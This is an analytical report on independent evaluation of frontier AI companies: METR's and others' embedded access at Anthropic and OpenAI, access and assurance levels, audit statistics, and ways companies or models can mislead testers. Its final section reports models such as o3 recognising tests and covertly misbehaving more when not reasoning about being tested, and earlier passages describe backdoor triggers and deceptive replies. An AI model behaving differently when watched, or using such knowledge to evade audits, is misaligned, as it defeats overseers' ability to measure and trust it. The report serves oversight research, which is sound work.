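Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. Six METR staff received company equipment and a place to work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). A Japanese news report by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, adds that their access was close to that of Anthropic's own risk-assessment team, and that Anthropic could not veto publication of METR's risk analysis.

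Under the previous terms, Anthropic could redact any part of a review or block it altogether. On 20 October, METR published a review on those terms, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). A Risk Report is Anthropic's own account of the dangers its models pose, and the reviewers had only the internal version of it. Anthropic did not redact or block the review, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

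Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes a much larger study that followed on 5 November, on how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, starting two months before the announcement. Their combined time was equivalent to about two and a half full-time posts. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. As at OpenAI, METR took no payment but accepted free use of the company's models.

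METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR based this partly on a score that combines many tests of ability. It estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving on this score 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR wrote that it would not be surprised if the true overall figure were 1.3 or 3, and guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the speed-up.

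METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could state its main conclusions freely and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that something is missing and roughly what it bears on, which is far better than a silent cut. But METR also writes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another analyst might have interpreted it differently, and outsiders can't check METR's interpretation without seeing the evidence.

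METR still disagreed with Anthropic publicly, despite redaction. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR accepted Anthropic's judgement that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that those models had already passed the threshold Anthropic meant as an early warning.

### Why companies hold evidence back

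Anthropic said it made the November redactions because the information could "accelerate other AI developers". This reason is commercial, but it also concerns safety, since a method that makes AI research faster would speed up every company that learned of it. Anthropic also says that some of what it knows could help people with bad intentions. It therefore argues for embedded evaluators, because a company that can't show its evidence to everyone can at least show it to an outsider who will report what the evidence supports.

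Giving outsiders access also creates more ways for secrets to leak. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using AI models. The key worked only for models that were already public, but a tester working inside a frontier company could leak more valuable secrets. Testers have secrets to protect too. If a developer sees the questions in a test, it can train a model on them, which makes the test worthless. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Position*, call protecting both sides "mutual privacy" and argue that outside evaluation can't work well without it.

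These reasons justify some redactions, but not terms as broad as the ones the companies have written. Under the open letter's proposal, a company could redact only what threatens a critical interest, and only for a time. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's reports, and OpenAI had the same right over the Hugging Face study. Nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns is non-public, so under such terms, what the tester can publish depends on the company's restraint.

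### OpenAI's four agreements

In *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (16 November), OpenAI named Apollo Research, Transluce, METR and Goodfire as its first embedded assessors. Each has a limited task. The table compares the terms for Apollo and Transluce with those of METR's study at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | How far AI is speeding up the company's research | Whether models try to undermine the company's control of them | How good the company's own tests of model behaviour are |
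| Duration | Eleven weeks | Four months | Six weeks |
| Redaction | Any non-public information | Confidential information, but not because a finding is unfavourable | Any non-public information, and all results on internal-only models |
| Staff conversations | About fifteen interviews | Mainly with pre-approved staff, and OpenAI must confirm what they say | None listed in the published terms |

Apollo's access lasts the longest. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), it describes a team of six who will examine models during training, in tests and in use inside the company. Apollo will publish two reports and can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions.

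The rule on conversations is stricter. As Mowshowitz quotes the terms, Apollo may not publish information from a discussion with an employee unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo could publish this if it found the gap in the logs or if OpenAI formally attested to it. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited its conclusions, but could not repeat what the engineer had said.

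According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee who has not been pre-approved approaches the assessors, the assessors must bring OpenAI in before having a substantive conversation. This rule has some merit, because an engineer may be mistaken or know only part of the story. But it gives the company a say over the kind of evidence most likely to surprise it, and an employee worried about a manager's decision may well prefer to keep quiet.

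Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, sets out the terms of its agreement in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. From early December, its staff, whom OpenAI must approve, can use a handful of models, read their raw reasoning and review some of OpenAI's unpublished tests for deception and manipulation. They can ask for more access, which OpenAI may refuse, and Transluce will publish a record of its requests and OpenAI's refusals. At least one of the models is for internal use only, and Transluce is not allowed to publish results about such models. This is an awkward gap, given Apollo's argument that some of the worst risks arise inside the company before release. Transluce's full findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so people other than OpenAI's managers will be able to compare them with the public report.

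METR's task at OpenAI is to look for bad behaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a model is rewarded for good results. METR can set its own priorities within that run. Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of neural networks, will write mainly for OpenAI's own researchers and publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. He also cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down.

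None of this gives testers the same access as an employee, and Transluce says so about its own agreement. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that it expects to deepen the relationships over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to staff who are not on the approved list. An OpenAI manager described the access as "deep" and said it covered the tools and models most important for judging the company's safety claims.

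Mowshowitz concludes that the agreements plausibly satisfy the White House Accord but fall well short of what Altman promised in September. That seems fair, since the accord requires very little and the agreements give outsiders a view of training that they rarely had before. Anthropic's arrangement comes closer to the September pledges, but its terms also kept most of METR's best evidence out of the public report. Wide access doesn't necessarily come with freedom to publish, and a company may find it easier to show everything to a tester whose report it can redact.

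### Can such testers check a company?

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), the blogger SE Gyges answers no. Gyges wrote this in September, before Anthropic had published any terms, but most of the objections don't depend on them.

METR refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models, and Gyges argues that a gift of a company's main product is still worth a great deal. METR also has an indirect financial connection to Anthropic. Its recent funding includes $10 million from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Coefficient Giving, a grant-maker whose main funders have invested in Anthropic, had financed that programme. Gyges suspects, but can't show, that the money was meant for METR from the start.

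Apollo, by contrast, generally asks the companies it works for to pay the market rate, but never accepts work where the pay depends on the result, according to *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025). It also keeps staff with a financial interest in a company away from evaluations of that company. The open letter would permit Apollo's fees. Both approaches leave a conflict of interest, because a tester who takes fees wants the next contract, while one who refuses them needs donors, and many AI safety donors have ties to the industry. Free computing is easier to defend than Gyges allows, because METR uses it for the test itself and can't do much else with it.

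Gyges also objects to testers' friendships with company staff. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre shared with people from those companies. A financial auditor with such close ties would normally have to step aside. AI testing is such a small field that a strict rule like this might leave almost nobody qualified to do the work.

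METR has about 35 employees and Anthropic has thousands, so METR can look at only a small part of what the company does. METR is the only organisation on the lists of both Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and is in early talks with several others, including Hugging Face. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' association, describes the supply of outside assessors as still "relatively nascent". EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, has said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Nobody can yet repeat METR's studies, because no other outsider has the data.

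The hardest objection to answer concerns power. Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. Amodei's comparison with banking is misleading on this point, and the accord doesn't solve the problem because it is voluntary. Illinois's compulsory yearly audits are closer to what Gyges has in mind. Expelling a well-known tester would do some damage to a company's reputation, but the company could instead let a pilot expire, which would attract much less notice.

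METR does not claim to be a regulator. In an older note, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, it says it has not meant to claim that it has audited anything or provides "meaningful oversight or accountability". It has also been more willing to criticise than Gyges's account suggests. Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 argued that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion, and METR published that finding even though it needed Anthropic's goodwill.

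METR can therefore embarrass a company, but it can't compel one to change anything. The day after the companies signed the accord, Apollo warned in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedding evaluators "may not amount to much" if their findings have little influence on the companies' decisions.

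## How much access, data and computing power does a test need?

AI companies have given outside testers anything from a few days with a chatbot to months among their own staff. How much access a test needs depends on what the tester wants to conclude. The claim that black-box access is too little goes back to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper and others, 2024). Newer experiments suggest that it holds much more for some tests than for others.

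### What each level of access allows

A tester with black-box access can show that a model is capable of something dangerous by getting the model to do it. Charnock and colleagues count several useful kinds of extra access as black-box, because they still involve only inputs and outputs. These include copies of the model saved during training, its raw reasoning, a switch that turns off the filters on prompts and replies, and a "helpful-only" version without the training to refuse harmful requests. If a public chatbot refuses to explain how to make a poison, the tester can't tell whether the model is able to. If the helpful-only version gives a wrong answer, the tester has better evidence that the model lacks the ability.

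Black-box testing can't show that a model will never do something. A model may contain a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a trigger such as an odd phrase, and a tester who doesn't know the phrase is unlikely to type it. Explaining a model's behaviour from outside is also hard. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, repeat a warning from Casper's paper that testers who know nothing of a model's design can misidentify the cause of an output. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, write that black-box testing mostly relies on "effectively asking a machine whether it is safe". That description fits tests that rely on a model's answers about itself, but it is too harsh on testers who set a model a hacking task and watch what it does.

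Grey-box access can reveal rare behaviour much faster. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous reply once in every 10,000 attempts. A tester who can only read replies needs about 30,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it. If the tester can also see the probability the model gives to each successive word of that reply, they can calculate the reply's overall probability in a single run by multiplying these together. But the tester has to think of the reply first, and the true risk is higher if the model could say the same thing in other words.

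Grey-box access may also include fine-tuning, which means training the model a little further on the tester's own examples. If this brings out a dangerous ability, the original safety training had probably hidden it rather than removed it. This matters most for models that customers can fine-tune. But neither fine-tuning nor word probabilities show how the model arrives at an answer.

With white-box access, the tester can look inside the network for the causes of its behaviour. Tlaie and Farrell describe concept erasure, in which the tester deletes the information about one feature, such as gender, from the model's internal activity. If the model's decisions then change, it had been using that information. The tester can also study gradients, which measure how strongly each input or internal value affects the output. Odd patterns in them can be signs of a backdoor. But even developers have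 limited insight into how their models work, so a tester who finds nothing suspicious inside can't rule out a problem.

Some models can recognise a test, which strengthens the case for looking inside them. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that testers must assume this affects every black-box result. It asks for access to at least the model's raw reasoning, fine-tuning, versions with fewer safeguards and the network's internal activity. Apollo, which charges companies for such tests, also proposes a parity rule: outside testers should get the equivalent of any access the company's own testers relied on, unless the company can show they don't need it. The rule would be fairly easy to follow, since the company has already built the tools, but it would give outsiders nothing that the company's own testers lacked.

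### Access levels for the EU Code of Practice

Companies that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice commit to giving outside testers "appropriate" access, but the code doesn't define what that means in practice. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed three levels of access, each including everything in the one before.

| | Access Level 1 | Access Level 2 | Access Level 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
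| Model | Black-box access, with the extras described above | Word probabilities, fine-tuning, control over how the model picks its words, and the safety filters' verdicts | All internal activity and gradients, fine-tuning towards a goal the tester sets, and the filters themselves |
| Information | Outline of the training data, standing instructions, details of safeguards, brief statements about the company's own tests | Detailed methods of the company's tests, and the settings of the model's tools | Breakdown of the training data, full internal test reports and transcripts |
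| Time | At least 20 working days | At least 20 working days | More than 20 working days |
| Suggested use | Minor updates and low-risk models | Models with a large jump in ability | Release decisions that depend on the result |

Charnock and colleagues match these levels to the Code's phrases "best practice", "the state of the art" and "more innovative" methods, though they accept that others may read the Code differently. Even their lowest level required more than some companies were giving. Apollo and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. As far as Charnock and colleagues knew, no outside tester had yet tried white-box methods on a model whose weights were secret.

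They treat information and time separately from access to the model, because a tester with a week can't make much use of a thousand pages of documents. More of one can make up for only part of a shortage in another. For example, access to word probabilities saves time by reducing the number of runs a tester needs. But a backdoor is very hard to find from outside, even with the full training data.

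### What an audit entitles readers to believe

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which grade how much confidence a reader can place in the auditor's conclusion, whereas access levels describe what a company hands over. They estimate the costs "with very high uncertainty".

| Level | Time and access | Example of a conclusion | What the audit could miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
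| 1: limited | A few weeks, black-box | Three weeks of tests found no evidence that the system reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Abilities that only skilled prompting brings out, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment | $300,000–$600,000 |
| 2: moderate | Months, grey-box, internal documents and staff interviews | The auditor reproduced the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release rules | Problems in systems the auditor did not sample, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
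| 3: high | Several years, white-box, authority to examine anything | The company has carried out no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Tampering with the monitoring equipment, collusion | Several million dollars a year |
| 4: very high | Continuous checks that assume the company may cheat | The company kept to an agreed limit on computing power | Entirely new methods of evasion, compromised chips | Several million dollars a year |

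Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought level 3 was very difficult at best and level 4 was infeasible. METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic with the interviews and internal data of a level 2 audit, but addressed only one question about the company.

The levels are meant to stop readers from concluding too much. A tester may correctly find that a public chatbot is safe while the company's staff use a stronger version with wider permissions. The company may also loosen a filter the following week. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for treating a finding about one part as a finding about the whole. They want each audit to state the conditions under which its findings hold, and they want the findings to lapse when those conditions change.

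Both scales rest on expert judgement and on practice in other industries. Nobody has yet shown by experiment how many more faults a level 2 audit finds than a level 1 audit. The effect of more data is much easier to calculate.

### How many cases are enough?

Suppose a tester wants to know how far a lender's approval rates for two groups differ, to within 5 percentage points. The tester takes n random cases from each group, and the true approval rates are p and q. The standard error of the difference, which measures how far chance typically moves the result, is √(p(1 − p)/n + q(1 − q)/n). Chance moves the result by more than 1.96 standard errors only about 5% of the time. For 95% confidence, the tester therefore needs 1.96 standard errors to come to no more than 0.05. Rates near one half are the hardest case, because p(1 − p) is then at its largest, 0.25. This gives:

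n = 1.96² × (0.25 + 0.25) / 0.05² ≈ 768.3

The tester needs 769 cases per group for a margin of 5 points. Halving the margin to 2.5 points takes four times as many, about 3,074. If the smaller group makes up 2% of applicants and the tester can't pick out its members in advance, the tester needs to collect about 38,000 applications to find 769 of them.

Small audits can easily mislead. In Gerchick and colleagues' example for New York's hiring law, a tool selected 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. The margin of error on that ten-point difference is about 14 points. A tool that treated men and women alike in the long run would still produce a gap at least that large in about one in six audits of this size.

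Rare failures need a different calculation. If a model fails at a rate p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 3,000 tests, this chance is 5% when p is about 0.001, and lower when p is higher. A tester who sees no failures in 3,000 tests can therefore rule out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 1 in 1,000. If there are no failures in 100 tests, the tester can rule out only rates above about 3 in 100. A model that passes all 3,000 tests could still fail nearly 1,000 times a day in a service that handles a million conversations a day.

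Both calculations assume that the tests are a random sample of the cases that matter. They account for chance variation, but not for an unrepresentative sample. Suppose the lender supplies records only from its city branches, where the gap is 2 points, although the national gap is 10. With 769 cases per group, the tester will probably report a gap near 2 points, give or take 5, and will be wrong. More records from the same branches would narrow the margin of error without bringing the estimate closer to the national gap.

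Similarly, 3,000 tests in English without a failure provide little evidence about failures in Swahili, and 3,000 rewordings of the same ten questions may provide little more evidence than ten tests. People who want to misuse a model search for the rare prompt that works instead of picking prompts at random, so an average failure rate is a poor measure of the danger they pose. A tester therefore needs some control over which cases go into the sample, as well as enough cases.

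### Can more data make up for less access?

In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, published in November 2026, Goyal, Cen and Ho simulated auditors with different resources and measured how well each did. Each simulated auditor was a small neural network, which they call a probe. It received what an auditor with a given level of access would see, and learned from examples with known answers. The researchers varied its access, its size (which stood for computing power) and the number of queries. They measured size in parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

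| | Fairness gaps | Substituted answers | Lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question for the probe | How large is the gap between two groups' average predictions? | Has the developer passed off the answer to another input as the real one? | Did the model lie in its reply? |
| Models under audit | 1,650 small classifiers | 1,500 small classifiers | Four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters |
| Access, from least to most | Yes-or-no prediction, raw score, three hidden layers | Yes-or-no prediction, raw score, three hidden layers | Text of the reply, word probabilities, hidden layers at six depths |
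| Data | 4 to 100 queries per estimate | 1 to 1,400 queries per model | 100 to 3,000 transcripts per model |
| Size of probe (parameters) | 500 to 200,000 | 500 to 100,000 | About 1,200 to 30,000 |

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into categories, such as "approve" and "reject". Hidden layers are the stages of calculation between a network's input and its output. The researchers always revealed these layers in order, starting with the one closest to the output.

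For fairness gaps, data mattered much more than access. More queries cut the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points, as long as the probe had at least 10,000 parameters. A larger probe cut it by 2 to 10 points, and more access by only 1 to 3. This makes sense because a fairness gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs. The auditor needs only those outputs, and the difficulty is collecting enough of them.

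Substituted answers gave the opposite result. A dishonest developer could reply to an auditor's query with the model's genuine answer to a different input. To make this hard to spot, the researchers chose the most similar input that the model placed in the opposite category with about the same confidence. They scored the probes by AUROC, here the chance that a probe ranks a random substituted answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. Probes given only the yes-or-no prediction scored 0.50, the same as guessing, however many queries they had, because a "yes" looks the same whichever input produced it.

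Averaged over all data amounts and probe sizes, access to the raw score added 0.08 to the AUROC, and the last hidden layer added another 0.06. The middle layer added almost nothing, but the layer nearest the input added 0.05, probably because it keeps traces of the input that later layers lose. Even with all of these, the average AUROC was only about 0.7. More queries helped once the probe had access to more than the prediction, but going beyond about 100 per model added little.

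The third task used real language models from Mistral, Google (Gemma), Meta (Llama) and Alibaba (Qwen). The models had judged whether simple statements were true or false, sometimes under instructions to deceive. A reply counted as a lie if the model had such instructions and gave a wrong answer about a statement it otherwise got right. With 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, the average AUROC was 0.92, slightly better than the 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers. With 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer, it was 0.98. Each deeper layer added at most 0.01, and a probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035.

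The averages hide large differences between models. Probes that used only the text of the replies scored 0.91 on Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral. Mistral was also the only model where deeper layers kept helping and more data could make up for missing access. A rule based on tests of Llama might therefore give an auditor of Mistral too little access.

These scores fell sharply on new kinds of lie. With full access and the most data, the probes' average AUROC was 0.99 on the kind of lie they had trained on, but 0.67 on new kinds. In one new kind, models changed their answer under pressure, and there the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing. Adding transcripts of the old kind usually made the results on new kinds slightly worse. This is again the problem of unrepresentative data, and it is serious because a real auditor doesn't know in advance what kind of lie to look for.

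A high AUROC doesn't mean that most alarms are correct. Suppose 100 replies out of 10,000 are lies, and a detector catches 90% of the lies and wrongly flags 10% of the honest replies. It will flag 90 lies and 990 honest replies, so only about 8% of its alarms will be correct.

Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that their exact figures may not carry over to a lender's system or a chatbot, because the classifiers in the first two tasks had five inputs and 56 hidden neurons, and learned from artificial data. The fairness figures also come from the best of 64 runs for each combination of resources, and an auditor with one attempt would usually do worse. But a better method than their probes might get more out of the same resources.

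The size of the probe is also a narrow measure of computing power. The probes were tiny, and much of the computing in a test of a frontier model goes into running the model itself. METR's study of the Hugging Face attack, for example, depended on free model usage from OpenAI. The finding that computing power mattered little for detecting lies therefore doesn't mean that testers can do without it.

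### Security objections and safeguards

Companies resist deeper access mainly because they fear leaks. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that Anthropic and OpenAI feared published findings could reveal trade secrets, but the access itself is also a risk. Charnock and colleagues note that word probabilities can reveal a model's size and design, and that gradients and internal activity might let someone reconstruct part of the model or even its weights. Someone who stole the weights could run the model without the company's safeguards. Testers who work for several companies might also carry know-how from one to another, and supervising them takes staff time.

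Hurel and colleagues drew on 39 experts to rate these risks for the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, with support from Google. They rated permission to change a model's internals as the most dangerous kind of access, because an intruder could plant a backdoor or remove safeguards. They rated ordinary querying among the least dangerous, though not risk-free. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have used large numbers of automated queries to copy the abilities of OpenAI's models. Keeping testers out does little to prevent such copying, because any paying customer can query a released model.

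The case closest to the companies' fears dates from February 2023, when Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers. The full model, including its weights, then appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. Hurel and colleagues acknowledge that some of the other threats are hypothetical, and many of their real examples did not involve outside testers.

A company can avoid a leak like Meta's by keeping the model's files on its own servers. The tester sends an analysis to run there and gets back only the results, which Tlaie and Farrell call "de facto white-box" access. Secure enclaves, sealed-off areas of a computer's hardware, could protect both the company's model and the tester's questions. Brundage and colleagues report that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried this, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

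Other proposals are routine elsewhere: accounts that expire automatically, physical security keys, background checks, confidentiality agreements and a duty to report breaches. Companies planning a merger use "clean teams", whose members see the other side's secrets but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest.

Some safeguards expose the test questions to the developer. Hurel and colleagues recommend logging and reviewing sessions and having the developer check testers' queries for suspicious patterns. Brundage and colleagues instead want an environment in which the company can't watch the tests, so that the questions stay secret. An independent body could hold the logs and open them only after a suspected leak, though both sides would have to trust that body.

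Working on the company's premises also keeps the files in one place. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that some developers may be more willing to give on-site evaluators deeper access. In 2025, Tlaie and Farrell called on-site evaluation the preferred format but "currently unfeasible". By August 2026, METR's staff were working at both OpenAI and Anthropic.

A company can also limit each tester to the access that the task requires. The results of Goyal and colleagues suggest that this may be much less than full access. If the company allowed enough queries, it could withhold its model's internals from someone measuring a fairness gap without weakening the test much. It could reveal a single hidden layer to someone looking for lies. But fixing such limits before the work begins would be unwise. An auditor of Mistral's model would have needed the deeper layers, and a tester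 looking for an unknown fault can't know beforehand where it will appear.

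## Can the company or the model mislead the tester?

Access, data and computing power help a tester only if the system behaves the same way in the test as in ordinary use. A company can make the system perform better in the test than it normally does. Some models also detect that they are being tested and change their behaviour, regardless of what the company intends.

### Is it the same system?

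A tester who sends questions to a chatbot over the internet gets back only text. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, lists changes a provider could make to save money: sending requests to a smaller model at busy times, storing the model's weights less precisely, skipping some of the network's layers, allowing less reasoning, or reusing its answer to a similar question. If the provider does this for only a small share of requests, the tester can't detect it from the text alone. Companies other than the model's developer could also mislead the tester. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) mentions routing services, which pass requests on to a model and could secretly substitute a cheaper one.

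A company that wants to pass a test would save its best behaviour for the tester. It has to know which requests are tests, and it often does, because regulators usually announce their audits. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a case that Reuters reported in 2025. Japanese regulators were looking for scams in Meta's public library of advertisements by searching for keywords and the names of celebrities. Meta tracked their search terms, ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the scams it found. This did remove those scams, but the regulators' searches no longer gave a fair picture of the remaining advertisements. Meta avoided a crackdown without paying to vet its advertisers systematically.

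### Fairwashing

The word "fairwashing" comes from *Fairwashing: the risk of rationalization*, a 2019 paper by Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues about misleading explanations. If a regulator asks a lender to explain a complicated model, the lender can look for a short list of rules that agrees with the model in most cases but treats two groups more equally, and present it as the explanation. In 2020 Fukuchi, Hara and Maehara described a similar trick with data, in which a company publishes a selection of its real decisions that looks fair and is hard to tell from a random sample. Researchers now use the term for any evidence arranged to make an unfair system look fair, including false answers to a tester's queries. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* describes substituted answers that auditors could not detect at all from yes-or-no predictions.

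A company may need very few false answers. Suppose a tester checks a lender's decisions on 400 applicants, 200 from each of two groups. The approval rates differ by 10 percentage points, and the tester tolerates a gap of 5. Each changed answer moves one group's rate by 1/200, or half a point, so the lender can pass by changing ten answers. In general, Godinot and colleagues show that the company must change at least

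(d − ε) × n

answers, where d is the true gap, ε is the tolerated gap and n is the size of the smaller group. If the smaller group has only 40 applicants, two changed answers can be enough.

The tester can plant some cases whose genuine answers they already know, perhaps because they submitted them earlier as an ordinary customer. Godinot and colleagues call these cases canaries. If the company changes a fraction f of its answers and fails to recognise each canary with probability q, then k canaries will expose at least one change with probability 1 − (1 − qf)ᵏ. When the lender changes ten answers out of 400, the tester has a 22% chance of catching it with ten canaries that it can't recognise, and a 72% chance with fifty. But canaries can be hard to collect, and a tester who could easily get hundreds would have little need for the company's cooperation.

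### Hiding the questions from the company

Godinot and colleagues propose an "oblivious" audit, in which the company doesn't know which of its answers the auditor will read. They assume that a regulator can compel the company to take part. They also assume that the company is willing to falsify any answer, but won't improve the model it uses for customers. The audit works as follows:

1. The company and the auditor agree on a long list of cases, called the candidate set.
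2. The company runs its model on every case and stores the answers. It sends the auditor a short code calculated from them, which doesn't reveal the answers but lets the auditor detect any later change.
3. The auditor picks a random subset of the cases and fetches the answers by private information retrieval, a technique that hides from the company which answers the auditor is fetching.
4. The auditor calculates the gap between the groups in that subset and passes or fails the company.

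Private information retrieval relies on a form of encryption that lets a computer do arithmetic on numbers it can't read. Suppose there are four answers and the auditor wants the third. The auditor encrypts the numbers 0, 0, 1 and 0 and sends them to the company. The company multiplies each answer by the matching encrypted number and adds up the results, which gives an encrypted copy of the third answer that only the auditor can decrypt. With a gigabyte of stored answers, each query takes about 0.12 seconds. Private information retrieval, as usually defined, protects only the person asking, but Godinot and colleagues say that the auditor also learns nothing beyond the answers requested, which would reassure a company with a secret model.

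The company can no longer falsify just the answers that the auditor will read. It has to change answers throughout the candidate set. It also needs a safety margin, because the gap in a random subset may be larger than the gap in the whole set. According to the paper's main theorem, the company can pass with probability at least 1 − δ if it makes about

(d − ε + √(2 ln(4/δ) / n)) × N

well-chosen changes, where d is now the gap in the whole candidate set, n is the size of the smaller group in the auditor's subset, and N is its size in the candidate set.

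This guarantee is weaker than it may look. The formula gives a number of changed answers that is enough for the company to pass, but doesn't show that fewer would fail. The chance of detection also depends on the fraction of answers changed, not their number. To just bring the gap down to the tolerated level, a company has to change the same fraction of a long list as of a short one. But it would then pass only about half the time, so the protection comes from its need to change extra answers as a safety margin.

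The researchers applied their formulas to models trained on three datasets: credit card customers, the COMPAS defendants and social media posts that might contain hate speech. They assumed that the company wanted to hide half of its true gap and that each canary had an 80% chance of escaping notice. They calculated the detection rates below for 50 canaries and did not stage any live attempts to cheat.

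| Data and groups | True gap (points) | Answers changed, ordinary audit | Answers changed, oblivious audit | Detection, ordinary audit | Detection, oblivious audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 16.4 | 39 of 1,389 | 156 of 2,778 | 68% | 90% |
| COMPAS, gender | 14.8 | 20 of 1,389 | 79 of 2,778 | 44% | 68% |
| Credit cards, gender | 2.8 | 38 of 6,750 | 152 of 13,500 | 20% | 36% |
| Hate speech, language | 0.8 | 7 of 18,225 | 26 of 36,450 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

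Godinot and colleagues report that their method often roughly doubles the chance of detection. This is largely a result of how they set up the comparison. In all seven of their cases, the safety margin in the formula was larger than the tolerated gap, so no number of changes could satisfy the theorem. They assumed instead that the company would remove the gap completely, which takes twice as many changed answers as halving it. A company that accepted a greater risk of failing could change fewer answers and would be harder to catch than the table suggests.

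Small groups are still a problem. In the hate speech data, the smaller group made up only 8% of the candidate set, and even 50 canaries would almost never have exposed the company. The company also knows the whole candidate set, so it can prepare a cleaned-up answer to every case in it. The canaries are the only check that those answers match the ones customers get. If the candidate set doesn't resemble the real customers, the company may pass while still treating them unfairly. Because the method needs a candidate set, it suits a lender's decisions better than open-ended conversations with a chatbot. An auditor could do without the set by sending encrypted questions to the model, but this takes far more computing and often requires changes to the model.

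### Trouble without deception

A tester can get misleading results from a company that isn't trying to mislead anyone. Godinot and colleagues mention a study of political polarisation on Facebook in 2020, during which the platform's algorithm changed without notice. Facebook also gave researchers data with a serious mistake, which undermined work they had already published. Studies of TikTok's interface for researchers have found that its data don't always match what users see in the app.

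A language model can give different answers even if nobody has changed it. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the result depends slightly on the order of the steps, which varies with the software and with how many requests the server is handling at once. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) points out that a tiny difference can change one word of a reply, and then every word after it. Getting two different answers to the same question therefore doesn't show that the company switched models. An honest company can reduce the confusion by freezing the version being tested and recording any changes, but the tester can't confirm from outside that it has done so.

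### Models that recognise a test

Even a frozen model may recognise a test and behave differently. This is called evaluation awareness, and it biases the tester's sample. Suppose a model recognises half of the tests, and misbehaves in 1% of runs when it recognises a test and in 5% when it doesn't. The tester will measure a rate of 3%, however often they repeat the same tests, but the rate in use will be 5% if the model never mistakes an ordinary request for a test.

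Apollo Research and OpenAI measured the effect by editing the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. When they removed passages in which the model considered whether it was in a test, the rate of covert misbehaviour rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. In a separate comparison, they inserted such passages and the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. This is good evidence that thinking about being tested affects the model's behaviour, because the researchers changed the reasoning but kept the task the same. The size of the effect is less certain, since a model might react oddly to reasoning it did not write.

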